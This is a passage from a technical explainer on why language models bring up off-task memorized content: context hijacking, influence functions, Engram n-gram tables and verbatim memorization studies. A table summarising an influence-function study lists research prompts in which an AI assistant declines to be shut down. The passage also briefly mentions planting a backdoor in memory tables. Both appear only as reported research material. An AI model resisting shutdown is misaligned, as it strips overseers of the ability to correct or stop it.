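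The head cannot set the strength of each pattern separately. With a as the earlier token, b as the current token and c as the next one, the strength has the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

The first factor is how strongly the head attends from b back to a, and the second is how much a promotes c. Neither factor connects b with c, so a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers call these bugs, but they think the arrangement is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall.

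The mechanism that produces the garbled phrase "In bay" can also bring up unrelated facts. One head in these models learned to raise the score of the token "nes" when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", which helps complete "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. It would raise that score in the same way in a text about an Israeli violinist whose surname begins with K.

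Elhage and colleagues left open whether such bugs persist in larger models, but they expected other parts of the network to hide them only partly. A deeper model can learn the missing connection because a later layer can respond to all three tokens together.

### Context hijacking

Larger models can also recall the wrong fact when the prompt includes a sentence that doesn't contradict the right one. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, call this context hijacking. In their first example, all four models completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". When a sentence saying that the tower is not in Chicago came first, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B answered "Chicago". An instruction-tuned version of Gemma did so only after a further sentence about the Chicago River, and LLaMA-7B only after the first sentence was repeated many times.

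The researchers then ran a larger test on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 factual prompts. Each prompt comes with a true answer and a false one, such as "Paris" and "Guam" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added text in two ways:

- an instruction not to think of the false answer, such as "Do not think of Guam"
- a true statement that mentions the false answer, such as one saying that the tower is not located in Guam.

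Adding one sentence made the false answer more probable than the true one in more cases, and the number of cases kept rising as the sentence was repeated, up to five times. This measure compares only those two answers, so a model could count as hijacked while giving a third answer the highest probability.

Most of these errors may be copying rather than lexical collisions, since the false answer is already in the prompt. But Jiang and colleagues also found that a related word can be enough to cause an error. For example, "France" can make a model favor the false answer "French". Something in the weights must link the two words, although they could be linked by meaning, as in semantic leakage.

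To explain hijacking, Jiang and colleagues designed a toy task called latent concept association. Each token stands for a combination of hidden yes-or-no traits, which they write as a string of zeros and ones. The model sees tokens that share most of their traits with the answer and has to work out the answer, which never appears in the prompt. Similarly, "capital" and "France" each describe something about "Paris".

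They proved that a one-layer transformer can achieve an arbitrarily low error rate on this task if the prompt is long enough and all its tokens are informative. In their construction, attention gives every token the same weight, and the value weights make each candidate answer's logit equal to the share of prompt tokens that differ from it in exactly one trait.

With three traits, suppose the right answer is 000 and the prompt contains 001, 001, 010 and 100. All four tokens are one trait away from 000, so it wins. Now add 111 to the prompt twice:

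| Candidate | Tokens one trait away, original prompt | Tokens one trait away, after adding 111 twice |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 011 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 101 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 110 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

The original evidence is still in the prompt, but 000 now ranks below both 011 and 101. In this account, hijacking works by adding tokens until the prompt resembles prompts associated with a different answer.

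Transformers trained on the task learned something close to this construction. Replacing their trained value weights with the constructed ones reduced accuracy only slightly, while holding the values fixed so that they did no remapping made recall much worse on short prompts. In a version of the task where only some tokens were relevant, the models also learned to attend mostly to those tokens.

The toy task ignores word order, so it cannot represent the effect of "not". GPT-2 seems to treat "not in Chicago" much like a mention of Chicago, so the task fits it better than it fits instruction-tuned Gemma, which responded somewhat to the negation. Jiang and colleagues claim only that the theory partly explains hijacking. They tested open models from 2024 and earlier, all far weaker than today's best.

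Jiang and colleagues point to an example from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as a sign that stronger models may share the weakness. The prompt describes a guitarist and singer named Elvis, the son of an actor, and asks for his surname. GPT-4 answered "Presley", but the right answer is "Perkins". This is closer to a lexical collision, since "Presley" was not in the prompt, and "Elvis" and the description of a musician presumably helped to bring it up.

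### Does matching become more abstract in larger models?

If larger models relied less on exact wording, they should have fewer lexical collisions. One way to investigate is to estimate which training passages contributed most to a given output. A method called influence functions estimates how much the output would change if one more copy of a passage were in the training data:

influence of passage z on output measure f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

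In this formula, ∇L(z) describes how training on the passage would change the weights, and ∇f describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. H⁻¹ corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight. Researchers approximate H⁻¹ because it is impossible to calculate exactly for a large model.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), mostly at Anthropic, applied influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They wrote or collected pairs of prompts and replies, then searched for the training passages that most influenced each reply.

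| Prompt and reply | An influential passage, smallest model | An influential passage, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| A word problem about selling clips to friends | A lawsuit over clips that held up an elevator | A calculation of how many friends each girl has |
| An AI assistant declines to be shut down | A political report containing "continue existing" | A novel in which a lonely computer talks to its crew |
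| An AI assistant rejects a deal between its own modules | A comment containing "race to the bottom" | An article on designing goals for AI agents |

For the smallest model, the top passages typically shared a few tokens with the prompt or reply and little else. The lawsuit is an example of such a lexical match in the training data, since only the word "clips" connects it to the word problem. For the largest model, the top passages were usually related in theme. English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of two of the prompts as the models grew. The models differed less on simple facts, where even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

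Grosse and colleagues also split the influence by layer in the largest model. Passages that acted through the lower and upper layers tended to share tokens with the reply, while those that acted through the middle layers were more abstract. This is compatible with the meaning-based patterns that Geva and colleagues had found in the upper layers, because an upper-layer key can respond to a topic while its value promotes particular next words. The most relevant result for collisions is that influence on memorized quotations and simple facts was concentrated in the upper layers, where passages tended to share tokens with the reply. A large model can therefore depend on exact wording when it recites, even if it matches abstractly when it solves a problem.

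A passage had significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the reply. If this holds generally, a shared name would mainly bring up what came after it in the training text.

However, the method could be hiding some lexical matches. Grosse and colleagues marked a passage as spurious when almost all its influence came from a handful of tokens. They generally left such passages out of their examples because the passages often seemed irrelevant to the prompt, but a match on a single word would produce the same pattern. They say they don't know whether these cases are errors of the method or real influence. They also searched only part of the training data and analyzed models before fine-tuning.

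In a later study, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the complete training data of an 8-billion-weight model, about 160 billion tokens, and compared the model with ones of 154 million and 1 billion weights on factual questions. As models grew and trained on more text, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact in question. Many influential passages still didn't state it, and seemed to reinforce a name, a common answer or a type of relation. A much older search method that ranks passages by shared words was better at finding ones that stated the fact, so a passage that states a fact doesn't necessarily have a strong influence on the model.

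Some studies cast doubt on the method itself. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that it performed poorly across several tasks and suggested that earlier successes came from the choice of case studies. In a more controlled test, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the passages that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, to check where a model had learned it. The passages that the method ranked highest were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. The paper also cites work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which a passage supporting the correct fact was among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

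Larger models therefore probably match more by meaning, but the evidence comes from one family of methods whose rankings are only partly reliable. The largest model in these comparisons was also far smaller than the best models of 2023, according to its researchers. Nothing in this work suggests that exact matching disappears. Feucht and colleagues found token induction heads in models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, and memorized quotations depend on exact wording by definition.

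### How far the nearest-neighbour description goes

The proofs that transformers use nearest-neighbour lookup cover only models with one or two layers, with labeled examples in the prompt. No one has proved that a large trained model works this way, and there are good reasons to treat the description of a collision as a lookup that returned the wrong neighbour as an analogy.

The main reason is that the weights do not contain a list of passages to search. The model spreads what it learned from the Linda puzzle over many keys and values that it also uses for other text. The measure of distance also changes from layer to layer, so two people with the same surname may be close in an early layer and far apart in a later one. Because many partial matches add up, the model can retrieve content that is not attached to the nearest item, as happened with 011 and 101 in the toy task.

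The analogy predicts that adding context that favors the right item should weaken a collision. The vote-counting model of Jiang and colleagues makes the same prediction, so an experiment that confirmed it would not show which description is right. Some systems include a lookup by design. Models with hashed n-gram tables return a stored vector for an exact run of tokens, and retrieval-augmented models search a collection of documents.

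## What happens when a model stores facts under exact word sequences?

Some recent language models store part of their knowledge in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. The same two or three tokens always retrieve the same entry, so a phrase with two unrelated uses has one entry for both. At least two released models depend on such tables for many facts about little-known people and works. No published experiment appears to show one of these entries bringing unrelated content into a reply, but this effect is easier to test for in these models than in an ordinary transformer.

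### Models that search outside text

An earlier way to give a model a separate memory was to let it search a collection of documents. DeepMind's RETRO (2022) processes text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a search program retrieves similar chunks from the collection, along with the text that followed them, and the model uses both to predict what comes next. The search compares embeddings of whole chunks, which should reflect meaning more than wording.

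The benefit of retrieval came mostly from matching wording. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) built their own version of the model and ran it with retrieval on and off. Retrieval cut the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 11% overall, but by 42% on computer code and only 3% on Wikipedia. For each predicted token, they counted how many tokens in a row, ending with that one, also appeared in a retrieved chunk. With a match of five tokens, the loss was 6% of its level for tokens with no match. For tokens with no match, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance.

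In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) found that the improvement on each chunk had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of tokens the chunk shared with the retrieved text, and 0.33 with the closeness of their embeddings. When they replaced the embedding search with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by shared words, perplexity, another measure of prediction error, fell from 10.87 to 8.95. Without retrieval it was 14.00.

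Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, later trained copies of a small model, each with a different limit on how many tokens a retrieved chunk could share with the input. The copies did about equally badly with limits up to about 32 of 64 tokens. With higher limits, perplexity fell sharply, so the model seems to need some closely matching text before it learns to use retrieval at all. Replacing one of every four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the input reduced the training data needed by about 40%.

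These experiments mostly measured how well the models predicted existing text, not what they would write. If RETRO retrieved an irrelevant passage, the passage would reach the output through the context rather than the weights, so it wouldn't cause a lexical collision. But the results show that a model with a separate memory can learn to use it mainly by matching tokens.

### How Engram works

Engram, which DeepSeek published in January 2026, puts the memory inside the model. An ordinary transformer uses its early layers to combine the tokens of a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that a table could do this in one step. Training fills Engram's tables along with the other weights, so their content counts as memorized.

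At each token position, Engram does the following:

1. It replaces the token with a standard version that ignores differences such as capital letters and a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the n-grams that end at the current token. After "Linda is a bank teller", these are "bank teller" and "a bank teller", if each word is one token.
3. It turns each n-gram into row numbers with hash functions, which are fixed formulas that convert an input into a number within a set range. Each n-gram length has eight hash functions, and each function has its own table.
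4. It reads one row of numbers from each table and joins the rows into one long vector, e.
5. It multiplies the content of e by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the model's vector at that position. (The original version also mixes in the results from a few earlier positions.)

The first step also makes some words share entries, because it turns "Apple" the company and "apple" the fruit into the same token. Changing the capitalization, a useful test in an ordinary model, may therefore not affect this lookup.

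The first four steps don't depend on what the text is about, so "bank teller" retrieves the same rows in a customer's complaint as in a psychology textbook. A feed-forward layer, by contrast, compares its keys with a vector that already reflects the context.

Context enters only with the gate. Engram calculates a key and a value from the retrieved vector, k = W_K e and v = W_V e, where W_K and W_V are learned tables of weights. The gate is

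α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d )

and the layer adds α × v. Here, h is the model's current vector, d is its length, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. Leaving aside some learned scaling, the gate therefore depends only on the angle θ between h and k:

α = σ( √d × cos θ )

In the 27-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained, d is 2,560 and √d is about 51. A cosine of 0.04 gives a gate of 0.88, and a cosine of −0.04 gives 0.12, so a small change in direction can open or close the gate. If the two vectors are at right angles, the gate is 0.5, which still lets half the content through.

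### Different phrases in one row, and one phrase with two uses

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own row. Some n-grams therefore share a row by chance, which is called a hash collision. Suppose two small tables have 11 and 13 rows, and a phrase consists of token numbers a and b. The row number is the remainder after division by the size of the table:

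| Phrase | a, b | Row in table 1: 3a + 5b, divided by 11 | Row in table 2: 7a + 2b, divided by 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank teller | 4, 9 | 57, remainder 2 | 46, remainder 7 |
| garden hose | 6, 10 | 68, remainder 2 | 62, remainder 10 |

The phrases collide in the first table but not in the second, so the joined vectors still differ. Engram uses several hash functions for this reason. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram, each table has about 16 million rows for 9.8 billion possible pairs, or roughly 600 pairs per row. Most of these pairs never occur in real text. Two phrases have about a 1 in 16 million chance of sharing a row in any one table, and almost no chance of doing so in all eight.

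A lexical collision occurs when the same n-gram has two uses. It differs from a hash collision between "garden hose" and "bank teller", which have no words in common. "Bank teller" has the same row numbers in every table whether it appears in the complaint or in the Linda puzzle, so extra hash functions cannot separate the two uses. Longer n-grams can, but only if one of the previous two or three tokens is a word that distinguishes them.

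Cheng and colleagues name hash collisions and words with several meanings as sources of noise, and they designed the gate to move towards zero when an entry contradicts the context. Of the parts they removed one at a time from a smaller test model, the gate caused one of the largest increases in loss.

The gate can reduce an entry's influence, but it cannot select one meaning from an entry that mixes two, because it multiplies the whole value by a single number. Engram's full design calculates four gates at each position, but all four multiply the same value. Later layers would have to remove the part of the value that doesn't fit. The entry consists of numbers rather than text, so it probably wouldn't contain the lecture on the conjunction fallacy, but it could make the lecture's first words more likely.

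The gate may also come too early to be accurate. In tests with a single Engram module, the module worked best at layer 2, just after the model's first round of attention. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model's vectors contain little context at that stage, which makes the gate less precise. Their larger models have a second module at layer 15.

### What the tables do in released models

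Two released models use this design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram modules, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar layer called Per-Layer Embedding. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that the Qwen model's n-gram tables hold 51 billion parameters and the rest of the model holds 125 billion. As the tables' n-gram vocabulary grew, the loss kept falling, but benchmark accuracy leveled off.

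*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each model depends on its tables by setting every row to zero and running PopQA, a test of facts about little-known people, works and places.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with n-gram tables | 2 and 15 | 2 |
| N-gram lengths | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Rows per table | about 16 million | about 20 million |
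| Merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple" | Yes | No |
| PopQA accuracy | 52.4% | 39.6% |
| Change with all rows set to zero | −36.8 points | −12.9 points |

Without its tables, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still wrote well-formed answers but got many more facts wrong. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the original Engram model's memory, it kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the answer. Neither model had trained with empty tables, so some of the loss may come from the disruption itself, but the difference between the two kinds of test suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

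The gates are largest for rare names. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was given the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one of its gates was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess. After Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, it answered Ellen Gilchrist, another novelist. They did not trace the source of that name. Across PopQA, this compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter.

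The same n-gram can also get very different gates in different contexts. Chen and colleagues measured gate energy (the sum of the squares of the four gates) in layer 15 for 288 occurrences of "a good" in reading passages. It was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason", so the gates themselves differed by a factor of about seven or eight.

Gate energy varied much less in layer 2 than in layer 15. For each frequently used row, Chen and colleagues divided the 90th percentile of gate energy across its occurrences by the 10th percentile. On the reading passages, the typical ratio was 4.3 in layer 15 and 2.0 in layer 2. On other English text, it was 8.8 in layer 15 and 2.1 in layer 2. The smaller ratios in layer 2 would be expected if the early gate has little context available. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has n-gram tables only in layer 2, so it could be worse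 at suppressing an entry that doesn't fit, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

These findings suggest that rare names are the most likely source of collisions. The gates tend to be large for rare names, and if nearly all the training text containing a name is about one person, the entry will mostly reflect that person. A prompt about someone else with the same name would retrieve the same entry. To prevent a collision, the gate would have to close for a kind of phrase where it is usually open.

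### Do hash collisions do harm?

Researchers disagree about how much harm the shared rows do. *TF-Engram* (2026) argues that storing a huge number of phrases in a small table makes the retrieved memory ambiguous, and proposes giving each phrase its own entry in slower, cheaper storage.

Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, tested whether removing collisions helps by comparing two small models with the same number of parameters. One used ordinary hashing, and the other gave each of the 100,000 most frequent n-grams of each length its own row. The average loss was 4.481 with ordinary hashing and 4.480 with separate rows, a difference far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Lin suggests that collisions may even help slightly by making it harder for a model to learn the quirks of individual phrases, but did not test this directly.

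Lin's models also gave larger gates to frequent n-grams than to rare ones, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found in the released models. The difference is probably due to scale, since Lin trained on only 82 million tokens and the preference for frequent n-grams was shrinking as training continued. Lin's result is weak evidence about rare names in any case, because those names still shared rows in both designs and an occasional irrelevant reply would barely change an average over all tokens.

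In another case, training made the memory almost useless. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two language models, Metis-1.6 Logos and Praxis, that Vollmer built alone. Both had hashed tables for 2-grams and 3-grams, and the tables in Logos had 1.77 billion parameters. By the end of pretraining on 805 billion tokens, the average gate value was at most 0.0031 at every place where the memory entered the network. Deleting the tables changed the loss on held-out text by less than 0.002 in either model, so Vollmer released both without them.

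Vollmer suggests two reasons but tested neither. One is that the layers before the memory already combined neighboring tokens, which left the tables with little to add. The other is noise from hash collisions. Each table in Logos had about 1.7 million rows, roughly a ninth as many as each table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so unrelated n-grams shared rows much more often.

The gate's design could be a third reason. Engram's gate compares the model's vector with the retrieved entry, but the gate in Metis uses only the model's vector and some learned numbers. For the same model vector, it therefore opens by the same amount whether the entry is good or bad. If enough entries were noisy, closing the gate almost everywhere may have been the best available solution in training. Vollmer also found that a bug in the training program had applied the wrong optimizer throughout pretraining, and cautions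 that all conclusions about the architecture depend on it.

### Has such a lookup produced off-task content?

The closest evidence comes from *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, in which Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added an n-gram memory to two older Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry. The memory raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about laboratory procedures from 46% to 53%. In a lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy on the same questions from 60% to 39%. Bi and colleagues say that retrieved information can introduce misleading shortcuts, but these scores don't show whether a shared n-gram caused any particular error, or whether the wrong answers were off-task.

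There appears to be no published study in which an n-gram table caused off-task content in an unmodified model, meaning one whose tables nobody has altered to plant a backdoor. Researchers could look for such a case by changing one entry at a time:

1. Collect prompts in which a phrase has an everyday use but also appears in well-known, unrelated text, such as "bank teller" in a complaint. Run each prompt many times and keep those that sometimes produce content from the unrelated text.
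2. Run a matched control for each prompt, with "cashier" in place of "bank teller".
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the rows for "bank teller" with average rows. Leave the wording and all other lookups unchanged.
4. For comparison, do the same to another phrase in the prompt that has a similar gate.
5. Run the matched control with the "bank teller" rows inserted at "cashier".

If the lecture on the conjunction fallacy disappears in step 3 but not in step 4, the model needs that entry to produce it. If the lecture still appears in step 3, the rest of the network can produce it without that entry. If it appears in step 5, the entry can bring it up even without the words. The researchers would have to replace the rows wherever the phrase occurs, including in the reply, because the model also looks up n-grams in its own output.

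A similar experiment could test hash collisions. Row numbers depend only on the tokens, so researchers can work out in advance which phrases share a row. They can then check whether content associated with one phrase appears in replies about the other. Neither experiment would require training a new model. Chen and colleagues have already modified the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to treat individual lookups differently.

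## How much matching text brings back a memorized passage?

Most tests of word-for-word memorization give a model dozens of tokens from the original passage, while the match in a lexical collision may be only a name or a job title. There is no fixed minimum amount of matching text needed to bring back a passage. A model needs less if the passage appeared often in its training data or contains very rare words, and the position of the match can also make a large difference.

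### The prefix test

In the usual test, researchers give the model the first part of a passage from the training data (the prefix) and let it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. If the output matches the true continuation, the passage counts as memorized. Researchers often make the prefix and the continuation 50 tokens each. A test this long would miss a recited riddle answer, which may be a single word.

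In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used a more flexible measure. They prompted a model with every run of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from a passage and recorded the longest stretch it continued correctly. To control what the model had learned, they resumed training two copies of saved versions of Pythia, a family of open models. Both copies trained on the same data, except that one copy's data also included passages from web pages published after Pythia's original data was collected.

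Training on a passage once had little effect. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, then reproduced at most about 12 tokens of it. It reached that number only with smaller training batches than Pythia's developers used, and larger batches lowered it. With 20 to 40 repetitions, the models reproduced longer stretches, and models that were better at predicting text in general memorized more.

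The researchers also scrambled the tokens of each passage. In all but one comparison, the models memorized the scrambled text less well than the original. A model that found passages by their unusual strings should have memorized the scrambled text more easily, because it is full of rare combinations.

### Is there a trigger word?

To find out which parts of a prefix matter, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's internal vector at one token and one layer with the vector a random text produced at the same position and layer. If the model still produced the next memorized token, that token did not depend on the replaced vector. They repeated this for every prefix token and every layer.

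The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the result with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the Dursleys of Privet Drive are proud to be "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on the name "Dursley", through features computed in a middle layer, while "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". In other passages too, some tokens depended on the prefix, while others followed from grammar or from the words just before them.

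Huang and colleagues conclude that no single vector in the prefix holds the whole passage. They also copied vectors from the model that had memorized a passage into the one that had never trained on it. This could make the second model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four.

The model produced the same ending when the prompt replaced the Dursleys with the Weasleys or the Slytherins, other names from the books. This counts against a simple account in which recall depends on one exact word, since a name with a related meaning was apparently enough. But the reworded prompts all kept "Privet Drive", so they don't show that the model can recall the passage without any distinctive shared wording.

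This also makes recall hard to block. Huang and colleagues applied methods meant to make a small model forget particular passages. With two of these methods, the model could still complete 22% of the passages in full from the original prefix. The figure rose to 56% when they counted a passage as completed if any of its roughly 1,000 altered prefixes worked. Part of the increase must come from having so many attempts.

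Rare words can still strongly affect recall. Huang and colleagues found that recall of passages without clear structure depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer tokens. Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, reviews other studies in which a few distinctive tokens identified a passage. In the most extreme case, reported by Morris and colleagues, a single token led a model to recite an entire sequence of Japanese words that resembled almost nothing else in its training data.

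Álvarez Lucendo proposes a measure called K-arity, the number of prefix tokens that a model has to combine before only one continuation is possible. For example, if the training data contains many Lindas and many bank tellers but only one passage that mentions both, the model has to combine the two terms to identify that passage. K-arity predicted which artificial sequences models would memorize sooner. Similar manipulations in natural language had no detectable effect, probably because ordinary text contains many overlapping cues, so no single cue is necessary.

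### The position of the matching text

A longer prefix usually improves recall. Álvarez Lucendo cites work by Carlini and colleagues in which recall rose roughly with the logarithm of the prefix's length. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues found an exception in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025). They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from public-domain books. Each book passage filled the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. The passages came in groups of 500, and each group appeared a set number of times, from 1 to 128.

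The table gives the longest continuation each model reproduced without error when given the first 50 tokens of a passage. The number in brackets is how many passages it reproduced at that length.

| Times in training | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
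| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

Short prefixes worked best at the start of a passage. Longer ones reduced recall in the smaller models, while the 8B model stayed accurate. When Xu and colleagues skipped the opening and took the prefix from slightly further in, recall fell sharply in all three models. Longer prefixes then helped, but never restored recall to its level at the start. They call this the offset effect, and attribute it to models relying on the earliest tokens in the context window to find a memorized passage. Hiding the start-of-document token from the 1B model barely changed recall from the opening, so that token was not responsible.

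The matching words in an ordinary prompt rarely come first, so a name halfway through a customer's complaint should be unlikely to make a model recite a long passage. However, every copy of a book passage in this experiment began at the same position in the context window. The Linda puzzle presumably appears at many positions in many documents, so recall of it may depend less on position.

### Uncertainty before recall

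A model's uncertainty about the next token is usually measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here, p(y) is the probability of token y, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model stopped following its instructions. Before the model produced memorized text, there was a large rise in entropy that lasted many tokens. This rise was usually absent when the model departed from its instructions in other ways. Ko and colleagues consider the rise necessary but not sufficient for this kind of recall.

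It can't be necessary for all recall, since a model given the opening of a famous book may predict the continuation with high confidence from the first token. The prompts in the study were also unlike normal requests. If the finding extends to normal use, collisions should be more common when a task gives the model little guidance about what to write next.

### Memorized text and merely likely text

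A model can pass the prefix test with text it would have produced without having trained on it. The Stanford AI Lab describes a case in which Pythia exactly completed a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training reached that passage, could complete the list too, so the exact completion doesn't show that the model memorized it from a single exposure.

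The most direct check is to train one model with a passage and another without it, then compare them. This is called counterfactual memorization, and it is far too expensive to do for every passage. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the finished model. A continuation s counts as memorized after a prefix p if it meets two conditions:

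P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation s after the prefix p, and P(s) is the average probability of s after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The researchers choose the cutoffs m and n.

Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 20% after "The murder was committed by" and an average of 4% after other prefixes. The ratio of the two probabilities is only 5, because the name is a common placeholder. If a rare name also has a probability of 20% after its own prefix but averages 0.001% after others, the ratio is 20,000. Only the rare name is tied to its prefix, even though both names are equally likely after their prefixes.

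Tiwari and colleagues estimated P(s) from 5,000 random prefixes. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The failure rate was highest for short continuations that named a person, place or organization. About 40% failed even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data.

These percentages depend on the cutoff n, which the researchers set separately for each model using text known to be easy to predict. The ratio only approximates the more compute-intensive comparison. On 50 examples where they trained models both ways, the correlation between the two measures was 0.71. They tested only base models, without instruction tuning.

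If the ratio is low, the lecture on the conjunction fallacy often follows other prefixes too, so "Linda" is unlikely to be its cause. But a high ratio can't identify which word was responsible, because the random prefixes differ from the original in every word, whereas a matched control can.

### Completing passages that were never in the data

Even a long exact completion doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete when given the first half. They deleted those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

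One explanation is that the deletion missed near-copies. For example, one sequence was a version of the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting exact matches for that version leaves every ordinary copy of the Declaration in place. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of all of them in the data.

A stricter filter then deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence on the list. Only about 1% of the sequences survived, and these were mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can continue such a pattern without having memorized the sequence.

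A search for the source of an off-task reply can therefore fail even when the content came from training. The model may have learned it from several near-copies, none of which contains the exact wording of the reply. (Short overlapping n-grams can also make old training data recoverable after further training, which is a separate effect of newly learned text.)

### How often does it happen in ordinary use?

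In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots 3,696 normal requests, such as writing a tutorial or a short story. They searched the replies for strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in 10 terabytes of web text, and excluded anything the model could have copied from the prompt. On average, these strings made up between 7% and 15% of a model's output.

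Much of this was ordinary phrasing, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches are stronger evidence of memorization, but they were much rarer. About 2.5% of replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest included 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article on black holes.

Two comparisons suggest that memorization contributed to the overlap. Models' news articles about events from before their training data ended had almost twice as much overlap as their articles about later events. People also reproduced less text than the models. In each type of writing, the typical human text contained no 50-character match, although some human film reviews were long copies of older ones.

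Asking for original text reduced the overlap on average, from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models, but models still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters. Aerni and colleagues tested models from 2024, so current rates may be different.

These figures don't give a rate for lexical collisions because they can include matches with relevant text, such as when a tutorial on changing a tire repeats sentences from other tire tutorials. To count collisions, researchers would have to check whether each match came from a source on an unrelated subject. They would also need another method to find off-task content that the model had reworded.

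### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds technical but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Scanning the papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. A commenter on a Retraction Watch (2025) article noted that the phrase disappears when the columns are read in order.

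Decades later, a second accident produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" again. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a translation error. By April 2025, it had appeared in 22 papers. The publisher Elsevier defended the wording in one of them before issuing a correction.

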